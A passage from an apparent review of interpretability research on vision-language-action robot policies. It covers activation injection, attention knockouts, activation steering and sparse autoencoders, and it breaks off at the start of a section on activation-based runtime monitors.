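The choice of metric matters even more for GR00T N1.5. Its rate is 57.0% when the researchers compare action vectors, but 6.7% when they compare the gripper's velocity and include ties. Ties make up only 5.6% of its steps, so they can't explain the gap. The 57.0% is also an average across suites whose rates range from 85.6% on Goal to 33.3% on Long. It is safer to say that injection stopped GR00T from doing the destination task than that it made GR00T do the source task.

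Injecting activations into SmolVLA's action expert gave an override rate of 78.6%, and the arm tended to reach for wrong locations. Injecting them into the backbone gave a rate of 25.6%, and the arm tended to stall. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its design, in which the expert's layers alternate between reading the backbone and processing the action tokens. But the intervention was also weaker, because with SmolVLA's code they could overwrite only the output of each feed-forward step, and the rest of the activation passed through unchanged.

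Several controls show that the content of the injected activations matters. When the researchers injected a random vector of the same size into π0.5, the override rate was about chance level, at 50% in one test and 45.5% in a larger test of 200 episodes. They also blended the recorded activations with the live ones. When the recording made up a quarter of the blend, 4 of 35 episodes followed the source task, and when it made up half, 34 of 35 did.

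In another control, the researchers shuffled the order of the recorded steps, and π0.5 still had an override rate of 87.0%. A shuffled recording can't reproduce a trajectory, so a high override rate shows only that the arm moved in the source task's general direction, not that it followed the same path.

Dynamic time warping, a stricter test, compares two whole paths after stretching them in time to match as closely as possible. By this measure, the gripper's path was closer to the source task's path than to the destination task's in 90.7% of 270 Goal episodes and 86.4% of 44 Spatial episodes, but in only 45.8% of 24 Long episodes. The researchers attribute the low figure on Long to episodes that ended early, which makes their paths look more like the shorter destination path.

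### The same test on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned the model on 335 human-controlled demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it then succeeded in 160 of 210 normal trials. They used two tasks for the injection, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

| Condition | Block-stacking activations, plush-toy instruction | Plush-toy activations, block-stacking instruction |
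|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 did the source task | 18 of 26 did the source task |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vector of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In all 26 trials with the plush-toy activations, the arm began by reaching for the toy. It went on to something else only in the eight trials where it failed to grasp the toy, which is soft and difficult to grip.

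The researchers then moved the source task's object 10–15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order. Moving the object by even about a centimetre was enough to make the grasp fail.

In these trials, the copied activations led the arm to a particular location, where it picked up whatever object was there. If the activations had meant "pick up the grey block", the arm should have gone to the grey block instead. This suggests that the researchers had copied a stored movement.

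### Why late injection resembles playback

The displaced-object result depends heavily on where the researchers injected. Layer 17 is the expert's last layer, so very little computation remains after it. If $\omega_A$ is the source run's starting noise and $v_1, \dots, v_{10}$ are the directions the expert predicts at its ten flow-matching steps, the final action is

$$a_A = \omega_A + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k .$$

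Overwriting the last layer fixes every $v_k$ at its recorded value. The destination run starts from different noise, $\omega_B$, so its final action is

$$\omega_B + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k = a_A + (\omega_B - \omega_A) .$$

This expression does not include task B's scene or instruction. On the real arm, the researchers reused the source run's noise, which removes the last term. The robot then executes the recorded commands exactly.

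Even a policy with a perfect concept of "the grey block" would therefore fail the displaced-object test. During the recording, it would have located the block and worked out a movement towards it, so the replay would send the arm to the block's old position. The test shows that the last layers hold movements, but it can't show how the policy chose them.

The best evidence on whether the coordinate locking comes from the injected activations is from the trials without injection. In those trials, the same policy, given the source task's instruction, reached for the displaced object in its new place. Grant and colleagues conclude that the locking does come from the injected activations. This doesn't fit well with their broader claim that fine-tuned VLAs learn movements bound to coordinates.

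The simulation experiments didn't match the noise. In two tests with fresh noise, the action differed from the recorded one by 2.18 and 3.73, although the recorded action's length was only 1.03. The noise mismatch may explain why the average cosine with the source in the blending experiment was lower at full strength (0.551) than at half strength (0.705). The arm could still drift towards the source task's target because fresh noise tends to cancel out over many steps.

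Playback also explains why π0.5 did so well with activations injected from another episode of the same task. It succeeded in 91.0% of these trials on Goal and 87.5% on Object, compared with 93.2% and 87.6% normally. An arm that replays an earlier episode can hardly respond to where objects are now, so LIBERO's layouts must vary very little between episodes.

Behavioural evidence from tests without injection indicates that policies trained on such data depend on location. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects away from their training positions, on which π0.5's success fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. They also found a Long task on which π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one consecutive block, but succeeded from 23 and 20 of the 25 in the neighbouring blocks. These results show that the policy needs familiar positions, but it could still represent the right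 goal and be unable to work out how to move to an unfamiliar place.

### Looking for a goal apart from the movement

Grant and colleagues propose that the backbone selects the goal and the expert produces the movement. Part of their evidence is that a linear probe on late layers identified the category of prompt with more than 99% accuracy in every VLA they tested. The categories appear to be ones such as correct, empty or negated, so a probe could score well by detecting that the instruction was missing or altered.

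Probes for the goal itself are more relevant. In π0.5's backbone, their accuracy rose from 56.4% at layer 0 to 76.4% at layer 13, then fell to 68.9% at layer 17. In the expert, it started at 64.0%, peaked at 66.4% and ended at 62.6%. The paper's 14-point gap compares the backbone's best layer with the expert's last. The gap is 10 points between their best layers and about 6 between their last, so the difference between the backbone and the expert is one of degree.

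The researchers also looked for a goal in a small part of the expert's activations. They applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate known categories, to 114 samples from four Goal tasks. The analysis identified the task with 71.9% accuracy. They then picked the 20 of 1,024 dimensions that contributed most, which hardly overlapped with the dimensions most involved in moving the gripper along each axis.

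They then copied only those 20 dimensions from one task into another, on five pairs of tasks. Copying all 1,024 had reduced success on the destination task to zero for four of the pairs. With only 20, the robot succeeded in every trial for three pairs and in 67% for a fourth. The researchers take this as evidence that goal and movement are separable within a layer, but acknowledge that it doesn't show control over the goal, since the robot kept doing the task it had been given.

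Even the evidence for separability is weak. Copying 15 dimensions related to movement did equally little damage, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the two sets. The policy may tolerate changes to any 2% of this layer. Copying 20 random dimensions would have tested that, but the paper reports no such control.

### Restoring the goal without an instruction

A much stronger experiment edits the backbone's activations at the positions of the instruction's words. The researchers replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of function words of the same length. They recorded the backbone's activations with the true instruction and with this filler, then used the difference to edit a run with the filler. If the edit supplies the goal, the robot should do the chosen task even though the filler doesn't name it.

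They tried three edits. A patch replaces the activations at the instruction's positions with their averages under the true instruction. A per-position edit adds the average difference between true instruction and filler at each position. The simplest averages that difference over the instruction positions $T$ to get a single direction,

$$d = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\left(h_i^{\text{true}} - h_i^{\text{filler}}\right), \qquad h_i' = h_i + \rho\,\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert},$$

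and adds the same direction everywhere, with $\rho$ setting the strength.

| Successes on the chosen task | Filler only | Patch | Per-position edit | Single direction | Random edit of the same size | Edit made for another task | True instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12/150 | 137/150 | – | 113/150 | 6/150 | 2/150 | 139/150 |
| SmolVLA | 0/50 | 44/50 | 26/50 | 0/150 | 0/150 | 1/150 | 46/50 |
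| X-VLA | 2/90 | – | 50/90 | – | 3/90 | 0/90 | 86/90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3/100 | – | 93/100 | – | 10/100 | 0/100 | 91/100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6/30 | – | 8/30 | – | 6/30 | 0/30 | 30/30 |

An edit restored the choice of task in every architecture except OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate backbone. SmolVLA's results come from five Object tasks, and the other models' results come from Goal tasks, where the scene alone doesn't determine the task. In π0.5, a single direction at layer 2 was enough for 113 successes in 150 trials and worked on nine of the ten tasks.

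This edit is a compact change in the backbone, and it determines which task the robot executes. Unlike in late injection, the expert still computes the arm's movement from live images, so the edit can't be replaying a recorded path. Of the paper's experiments, this one comes closest to showing an intent in the functional sense.

The edit worked at layers 2 and 5 of π0.5's backbone but failed in earlier tests at layers 9 and 13. At layer 2 the activations are still close to the instruction's words, so adding the difference may just restore the instruction. The researchers also computed each edit from the same scene in which they tested it. They note that the edit restores a goal the policy can already execute, and that they didn't test it against a competing instruction. They also didn't move the target to see whether the arm followed it, though they had done so for the late injection.

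### What the prompts changed

Grant and colleagues argue that policies use the instruction mainly when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. With the correct prompt, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 each completed at least 93% of Object tasks and at least 93% of Goal tasks. With an empty prompt, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 96.0% of Object tasks but only 12.0% of Goal tasks. X-VLA fell to 60.0% on Object and 10.0% on Goal, and GR00T N1.5 fell to 70.0% and 0.0%.

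SmolVLA failed all 500 episodes on Object with an empty prompt, even though the scene is enough to identify the task. On MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, removing the prompt from a different SmolVLA checkpoint lowered success on easy tasks only from 85.0% to 82.0%. Dependence on the prompt therefore varies with the training run as well as the scene.

When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 trials. When they changed the object's name in a fixed scene, they found no significant difference in where the gripper ended up. They conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to start but doesn't use it to decide where to go. This can't be right on Goal, where π0.5 has a success rate above 90% on ten different tasks that start from the same scene. The gripper's final position is probably too crude a measure to detect the name's effect.

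### Cutting the connections instead

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, approached the question from the other side and blocked information from reaching the action tokens. In an attention step, each position compares its query $Q$ with the keys $K$ of other positions and draws on their values $V$ according to the match. The researchers added a mask $M$ to the scores:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d} + M\right)V .$$

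Setting an entry of $M$ to $-\infty$ gives that connection a weight of zero. If the policy then fails, it needed the connection. The test can't show that the connection is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and Shi and colleagues leave that to future patching experiments. They ran 200 episodes per suite for each condition, with the connection blocked in every layer:

| Connection blocked in π0.5 | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
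|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Action tokens to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Action tokens to images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Words and images to each other, in the backbone | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Words and images to each other, and action tokens to text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 relies mainly on a path from vision to action, which limits the role of language. The Goal results suggest, more specifically, that the request moves from the words into the image positions, where the action expert reads it. A policy can't succeed on Goal without knowing the request, yet blocking the action tokens from all text didn't lower success. Blocking the exchange between words and images inside the backbone reduced success to 11.5%, even though the action tokens could still read the instruction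 directly.

If most of the transfer happens between layers 5 and 9, this would explain why the edits in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* worked at layers 2 and 5 but not at 9 and 13. It also matters for choosing where to probe, because a probe on π0.5's instruction tokens may identify the requested object perfectly while reading positions that the action expert barely depends on.

In OpenVLA, by contrast, blocking the action tokens from the text reduced the success rate to zero on every suite, while blocking them from the images left it between 1.0% and 44.0%. However, the text condition removed the whole prompt, including the standard question around the task, so some of the drop may come from losing that fixed wording.

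A policy can fail after a knockout because it needed the blocked connection or because the cut produced activations it couldn't handle. On Long, π0.5 had no successes when the exchange between words and images was blocked. When Shi and colleagues also stopped the action tokens from attending to the text, success rose to 71.5%, although the policy had even less information. Without input from the images, the text activations had probably become so unfamiliar that attending to them hurt the policy more than it helped.

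### Changing one kind of word at a time

The action expert may respond to some parts of an instruction more than others. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, took 10,000 timesteps from recorded LIBERO-Long demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways. They used synonyms, more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), opposite directions ("left" for "right"), objects absent from the scene, and an empty string. They then ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on the altered instruction and restored the original activations at one layer of the action expert at a time. The effect of layer $\ell$ is

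$$E(\ell) = L(\text{original activations restored at } \ell) - L(\text{altered run}),$$

where $L$ is the policy's error in predicting the demonstrated movement. A negative value means that restoring the layer reduced the error.

Direction words and empty instructions had large effects, while naming an absent object had little effect. In GR00T, replacing an object's name with the name of an absent object had about the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. The movement generator seems to respond to a change in the noun but not much to the new noun's meaning. This is to be expected on Long, where eight of the nine scenes have only one task.

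In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in the early layers, where the generator reads from the backbone. In π0.5, they were strongest in the earliest layers and some later ones. Both patterns suggest that language affects movement well before the last layers, where Grant and colleagues made their main injection.

Much of this evidence rests on attribution patching, which estimates each layer's effect from gradients instead of rerunning the network for every layer. For GR00T, the estimates correlated closely with the exact results ($r = 0.946$). For π0.5 there was almost no correlation ($r = 0.089$), and the estimates for direction words were close to zero or slightly positive at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, where the exact method found clearly negative effects. Direction words seem to matter in π0.5, but only the exact measurements support this, and Wulff and Cangelosi made those for only some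 of the layers.

A large change in movement can also come with a small change in activations. In GR00T, swapping left and right had some of the largest estimated effects, yet the overall geometry of the activations hardly changed. Measuring only how far activations move could easily miss the part that redirects the arm.

Wulff and Cangelosi always measured error against the original demonstration. If the altered instruction says "right plate" and the policy correctly aims for the right plate, its measured error goes up. The results show where the words influence the movement, but not whether the policy obeys them. No robot moved in any of these tests.

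### When copying a readable target does little

Two smaller patching experiments show how much the outcome depends on the layer. *STAGE* (2026) reports a preliminary test on the original OpenVLA, using 100 examples. For each example, the test copied layer 16 activations from a run whose instruction named a different target object into a run with the original instruction. Only 37% of the copies moved the action towards the one for the new target. Copying changed the action considerably, but on average left it slightly farther from the new target's action than before (1.344 compared with 1.290).

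A probe could read the target from these activations, but copying them did not reliably redirect the arm. The test covered only layer 16 of OpenVLA's 32 layers, and the policy may use the target at a different depth.

At the other extreme, *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that task information controls the action through a single block in a model called VLA-Adapter. When the researchers reworded an instruction, the predicted action changed. Replacing this block's activations with those from the original wording removed 96.8% of the difference, and using activations from another task shifted the action towards that task. But the block is the last of the model's 24 action blocks, so this result has the same weakness as Grant and colleagues' late injection. A patch that close to the output would redirect the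 arm whether it carried a goal or a nearly finished movement.

### Benchmark policies and broadly trained ones

The policies in these experiments had mostly learned from a narrow set of demonstrations in familiar layouts, so memorised movements worked unusually well. Grant and colleagues predict that policies trained on more diverse data will be harder to override, but they tested only the amount of data. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 episodes of the same ten Goal tasks, and injection overrode the policy in all 54 trials at each size.

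Late injection can't test this prediction. Once the last layer is overwritten, the scene and instruction no longer affect π0.5's movement, so even a version trained on thousands of homes would replay the recording. A valid test has to let the policy respond to the scene, for example by editing the goal at the instruction's positions and then moving the target. A broadly trained policy might follow the object to its new location, while a policy trained on a benchmark would reach for the old one.

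## Steering behaviour through internal directions

Steering means changing a policy's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, without retraining. The copying experiments replaced whole blocks of activations, but a steering edit usually adds a multiple of one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. If a policy has a direction for "milk" that is separate from its directions for path and speed, adding the "milk" direction should send the arm to the milk, and the policy should still compute the movement.

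Most steering experiments change how the robot moves, such as how fast its arm travels or how high it lifts. These results show that a direction affects movement, but the robot does the same task before and after the edit. Only edits that change which object the robot picks up, or which goal it pursues, are direct evidence about intent. Both kinds of result are more convincing if a random edit doesn't have the same effect, the robot still completes its task, and the edit works in scenes other than the ones used to find it.

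### Turning up the word "slow"

Häon and colleagues looked for steering directions in the feed-forward steps, without training a probe. A feed-forward step outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors, which they call value vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i .$$

The value vectors $w_i$ are the same for every input $x$, and only their weights $f_i(x)$ change. OpenVLA has about 352,000 value vectors. The matrix that converts the final activation into token scores can also convert a value vector into token scores, which show the tokens that the vector promotes most. In π0-FAST, the version of π0 that outputs discrete action tokens, the top tokens for one value vector include "slow", "slowest" and "calm".

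To slow the arm down, the researchers choose a cluster $S$ of value vectors with related top tokens and clamp their weights to a constant $\alpha$:

$$\tilde f_i(x) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i \in S,\\ f_i(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The researchers tested this in OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, with ten rollouts per task for each setting. On average, "fast" clusters moved the gripper 27.7% farther than "slow" clusters. Effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, which suggests that the difference didn't always go in the expected direction. The simulation had no random-vector baseline, and the researchers measured displacement rather than task success, so erratic arm movement could also have increased the distance.

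The test on a UR5, an industrial robot arm, is more convincing. The researchers fine-tuned π0-FAST on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, split equally among low, medium and high paths, all with the same instruction. Clamping six value vectors for "low" produced the lowest paths over ten trials, while clamping six random value vectors made little difference. The network had apparently linked the word "low" to low movements, although the instruction never mentioned height. Vectors for "high" had little effect, perhaps because the policy's normal path was already high.

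A similar test of speed provides weaker evidence because the robot always executed the unsteered action. The researchers calculated what the steered policy would have done at each step and compared the sizes of the movements. They also fine-tuned a separate model for each task and steered it only on that task. They warn that the meaning of a value vector can shift between models and tasks.

### The smallest edit that changes a reading

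Top tokens are only an indirect guide to what a direction does to the arm. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, started instead from the quantity they wanted to control. They averaged the backbone's activations over all tokens to get a vector $x$, and trained a linear probe, which they call an observer, to predict the quantity:

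$$\hat\xi = w^\top x + b .$$

If this reading falls outside the desired range, they look for the smallest edit $u$ that moves it to the nearest edge of the range, $\xi^\star$. The edit has to satisfy

$$w^\top (x + u) + b = \xi^\star, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w^\top u = \xi^\star - \hat\xi .$$

Any edit is the sum of a part along $w$ and a part $v$ at right angles to it, $u = c\,w + v$. Since $w^\top v = 0$, the part $v$ makes the edit longer without changing the reading, so the smallest edit has $v = 0$. That leaves $c\lVert w\rVert^2 = \xi^\star - \hat\xi$, which gives

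$$u = \frac{\xi^\star - \hat\xi}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w .$$

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with $w = (0.3, 0.4)$, $b = 0$ and $x = (0.2, 0.3)$. The observer reads a lift of 0.18 metres, which is above the limit of 0.10. Since $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 0.25$, the edit is $-0.32\,w = (-0.096, -0.128)$. The new activation is $(0.104, 0.172)$, from which the observer reads 0.10. The edit has a length of 0.16, whereas changing only the second coordinate would have required a change of 0.20.

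Buurmeijer and colleagues add $u$ to every token, which shifts the average by exactly $u$. They make no edit when the observer's reading is already in range. This method guarantees the observer's reading but not the robot's behaviour.

In π0 and π0-FAST, pushing activations along the observer's direction for vertical movement changed the commanded movement, and stronger pushes generally had larger effects. Gripper commands responded less consistently.

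The researchers then let a steered π0.5 control the robot, running 100 LIBERO-Spatial rollouts for each method. They set either a 10 cm maximum or a 20 cm minimum on how high it lifted the object during transport. The edit met both limits much more often than the unmodified policy did, and task success stayed high. Drawing 100 candidate movements from the unmodified policy and choosing the best met each limit less than 10% of the time. Value vectors met the 10 cm maximum about 74% of the time and never met the 20 cm minimum. Clipping the arm's commands also worked well, so controlling height doesn't require an internal edit.

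The edit also changed where the robot gripped objects. In simulation, π0.5 gripped a wine bottle by its base in 28% of trials without the edit and 73% with it. On a real arm, it gripped a coffee-filled mug by the handle in 14% of 50 trials without the edit and 74% with it. It successfully grasped the mug in both conditions.

Buurmeijer and colleagues report no random-direction baseline. For the hardware tests, they fitted the observers to the 50 rollouts of the unmodified policy on the same task, so the results don't show whether an observer trained on one mug would work on another.

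### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A probe needs a label before it can find a direction. A sparse autoencoder finds many directions without labels, by learning to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$ and sets all but the largest to zero. Its decoder then adds up one direction $d_i$ per feature:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

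Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$. Because only a few features can be active at once, the autoencoder reconstructs $h$ more accurately if each feature captures something that recurs as a unit, such as the gripper closing. Researchers hope these features will be easier to interpret than individual neurons, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained such autoencoders on OpenVLA and π0.5, with an average of about 64 active features per activation. A close reconstruction turned out to be a poor guide to whether the policy still worked. The reconstructions at OpenVLA's layer 16 captured 99.9% of the variance, but using them in place of the real activations cut success from 68.0% to zero. In π0.5, success stayed above 95%. To avoid this damage, the researchers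 keep the original activation and add only the change due to the features they are editing:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i .$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the chosen features, and $\alpha = 2$ doubles them. If a feature is inactive, $z_i$ is zero and no value of $\alpha$ can switch it on.

They used the arm's path to decide which features to test. They found the points at which the path bends, grouped those that recurred across rollouts of the same task, and ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at these events. They then removed the top features one at a time and compared the result with removing the most active features or random ones. The ranges below cover the four layers tested in each part of π0.5:

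| Where one feature was removed | Success without edit | Event-ranked feature | Most active features | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone | about 97% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, features tied to events mattered more than features that were merely very active. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from completing its task. But Jin and colleagues found that removing a feature lowered success on a different task by about the same amount as on the task they had used to select it. Such features probably support movements that many tasks share, so they are poor candidates for representing one task's intent.

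Removing 16 random active features at once from π0.5's backbone had a larger effect. Doing this at layer 0 cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.8% to 8.0%, and on the other suites to between 53% and 77%. Because Goal is the suite that depends on the instruction, the edit may have damaged the model's representation of the instruction in particular, but success rates alone can't confirm this.

Amplifying a feature can also change how a robot moves without making it fail the task. On each of two bowl tasks, the researchers tested six action-expert features, three from their rankings and three chosen at random. For each task, they found one feature that made the robot lift the bowl higher, by 6.1 cm on one task and 7.2 cm on the other at $\alpha = 1.5$, and the robot succeeded in all 50 trials. One of these features came from the random sample, so the rankings were little help in finding a feature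 that controls height. The researchers trained separate autoencoders for the two task suites, so the result doesn't show that either feature works elsewhere.

Ranking features by events in the arm's path is also a poor way to look for intent. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a switch from one object to another if the arm's path stays the same. It could therefore miss a feature that distinguishes milk from ketchup when the cartons stand side by side.

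### What the linear representation theorem proves

Steering along a probe's direction assumes that a direction that predicts a quantity can also control it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves this assumption for an idealised policy.

One argument is that results from language models don't carry over directly because a robot's actions change its physical state. An edit to the activations changes the action, the action moves the arm and perhaps an object, and the cameras then send the network new images. A language model also reads back its own output, but with no physical system in between. For a robot, the same edit can have different effects in different states. For example, raising the gripper lifts a mug only if the gripper is holding it.

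Jeong and colleagues therefore ask whether the activations can predict a quantity after an action as well as before it. Let $x$ be the physical state, $\lambda(x)$ the network's representation of it, $u$ a chunk of actions, and $F_u(x)$ the state after those actions. A quantity $\psi$, such as a mug's height, is linearly readable in their sense if

$$\psi(F_u(x)) = \langle \lambda(x), \gamma_\psi(u)\rangle .$$

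An ordinary probe has one fixed direction. Here the direction $\gamma_\psi(u)$ depends on the action, because different actions will move the mug differently.

Their simplest example is a vehicle with sideways position $p$, heading $\theta$, speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$, where $\dot p = \theta v$ and $\dot\theta = \omega$. After a time $H$, its sideways position is

$$p(H) = p\cdot 1 + \theta\int_0^H v(t)\,dt + 1\cdot\iint_{0\le t_1\le t_2\le H}\omega(t_1)\,v(t_2)\,dt_1dt_2 .$$

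Each term is a number from the starting state multiplied by a number from the action. The last integral counts turning that happens before driving, which matters because a vehicle that turns left and then drives ends up somewhere different from one that drives first. A network that represents $(p, \theta, 1)$ can therefore predict the result of any action as a weighted sum of those values, with weights that come from the action.

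The general proof uses an infinite series of the same form. The integrals of the action are together called its signature. The proof cuts the series off after finitely many terms and puts the state's part of each remaining term into $\lambda(x)$. A large enough representation can then predict any finite set of quantities to within any permitted error. This proves that a suitable representation exists, but not that training produces one.

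The theorem assumes that the state changes linearly with the commands, that the commands are bounded and that the time horizon is short enough for the series to converge. It also assumes that the dynamics are analytic, a very strong form of smoothness. This is hard to reconcile with manipulation, because an analytic function that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere on its connected domain. If a mug in such a model stays still whenever nothing touches it, it can therefore never move, even when pushed.

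For steering, Jeong and colleagues also assume that the representation sets the policy's probabilities in a particular exponential form and that the linear reading is exact. Moving a distance $\alpha$ along the steering direction then reweights the possible actions:

$$\pi_\alpha(u) \propto \pi_0(u)\,e^{\alpha\psi(F_u(x))} .$$

Actions that lead to a higher $\psi$ become more likely. Differentiating the expected value gives

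$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[\psi] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[\psi^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[\psi]^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\alpha}[\psi] \ge 0 ,$$

so the expected value never goes down as $\alpha$ increases. Suppose a policy is equally likely to lift a mug by 0 or 10 cm, for an average of 5 cm. With $\alpha = 0.1$ per centimetre, the chance of the higher lift rises to 73% and the average to 7.3 cm. If the policy always lifts the mug by the same amount, the variance is zero and steering does nothing. The guarantee covers one action chunk from one state, not a whole task.

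The researchers then tested OpenVLA-OFT on one LIBERO-Long task with two mugs and two plates. In held-out episodes, linear probes that took the action into account predicted how a chunk of actions would move the mugs, with an $R^2$ between 0.90 and 0.98. This policy is deterministic, so the steering theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Instead, the researchers calculated how a change in the activations would change the action, then used the probe to choose a direction. The table shows the median change in each quantity when they moved from a strong push in one direction to an equally strong push in the other, with 20 states per quantity:

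| Quantity to increase | Probe combined with the policy's action calculation | Probe for the current value | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White mug's height | +12.9 mm | −2.2 mm | −0.6 mm |
| White mug's closeness to its plate | +11.9 mm | −11.3 mm | −1.8 mm |
| Gripper's closeness to the white mug | +8.9 mm | 0.0 mm | +0.2 mm |
| Gripper's closeness to the yellow-and-white mug | +9.3 mm | +2.9 mm | −0.4 mm |

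The probe for the current value decoded the white mug's height with an $R^2$ of 0.956, but steering along its direction lowered the mug slightly. This is a clear case where a probe can read a quantity but its direction doesn't control that quantity. Random directions also had very little effect, which makes this one of the better-controlled steering results.

None of this establishes that the policy represents intent. The theory holds the instruction fixed, and the experiment edits the last layer, just before the network computes the action. When Jeong and colleagues steered the gripper towards the yellow-and-white mug for 2.4 seconds, it ended up 24.1 cm from that mug instead of 26.9 cm, but was still heading for the white mug.

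### Edits that change which object the robot picks

Jin and colleagues tried to use value vectors to steer which object a real robot arm approached. They put red and yellow chips on the table, told π0.5 to "approach the chips", and turned up six value vectors for one of the colours. Over ten rollouts per condition, the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. Suppressing some sparse features kept the arm farther from the chips it had been told to approach, but this could also be because the suppression disrupted the arm's movement.

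Buurmeijer and colleagues had much more success with their observers. They gave a real robot running π0.5 a choice between a banana and a metal fork for a blender, and between a glass bowl and a plastic one for an oven. In 50 rollouts per method, it chose the safe object at these rates:

| Safe choice | Unmodified policy | Changed prompt | Value vectors | Observer-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
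| Banana, not fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl, not plastic | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The robot successfully handled the object it chose, although the researchers didn't test whether it finished loading the blender or the oven. This result bears more directly on intent than the lift-height results, because the edit changed which task the robot carried out. The observer's label was also the object the robot took, not one named in an instruction. And because the edit is in the backbone, the action expert still has to generate a movement from the edited representation, unlike in the late-injection experiments.

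It is less clear what the edited direction represents. The observer's training rollouts may include frames where the arm was already moving towards the banana, so the observer could have learned to detect the arm's position. The edit could then work by making the backbone's activations look as if the reach had already begun. If the banana was usually on the same side of the table, the direction could also represent movement towards that side. Moving the objects after fitting the observer would distinguish these explanations from a choice of object. The unmodified policy also chose the two objects almost equally often, so a small edit might have been enough to change its choice. A baseline using random directions would show how specific the effect was to the edited direction.

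Another approach is to edit the activations at the instruction's words. *Task reconstruction and extrapolation for π0 using text latent* (Quanyi Li, 2025) averages these activations over demonstrations of a task to get the task's "text latent". Interpolating between the text latents of two tasks during an episode can redirect π0 from one to the other, so that it combines parts of both. This changes the task rather than a detail of the movement. But the edited activations come from the words themselves, as in the instruction-position edits in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, so the method may amount to giving the policy a different instruction. The result is therefore stronger evidence that π0 can act on a blended request than that it holds an intent separate from the request.

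In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used sparse features to steer which object π0.5 went for under an empty prompt. They first used activation statistics to separate features that seemed general from those that seemed to reflect memorised episodes, then labelled features by comparing their activity with video of the robot. Jin and colleagues object that a feature may be active during a behaviour without causing it, so the steering tests matter as a check on causation.

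When given an empty prompt, π0.5 usually carries out a default task, as Jang and colleagues found on LIBERO-Goal. A feature that redirects the arm then has to override that default, but not a request for something else. A harder test would be to move the milk carton to a new place, ask for the ketchup, and turn up a feature for the milk.

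## Monitoring a running robot from its activations

A runtime monitor watches a robot at work and raises an alarm when something seems wrong, so that the robot can stop or ask for help. A policy's activations are a convenient input because the network computes them anyway. A monitor might report whether the task is progressing, whether it is about to fail, or whether the robot is doing a different task from the one in its instruction. If someone asks for the milk, the three reports should differ like this:

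| What the robot does | Progress monitor | Failure monitor | Mismatch monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the milk in the basket | On schedule | No alarm | No alarm |
| Picks up the milk and drops it | Behind schedule | Alarm | No alarm |
| Puts the ketchup in the basket smoothly | Probably on schedule | Depends on its training data | Alarm |

Most monitors that read activations track progress or failure, so they could miss the ketchup case.

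### Falling behind schedule

The progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues predicts the fraction of the task remaining from the activations of π0.5's backbone. To turn it into a monitor, they compare its prediction $\hat\zeta_t$ at step $t$ with a schedule based on the average length $\mu_T$ of successful demonstrations:

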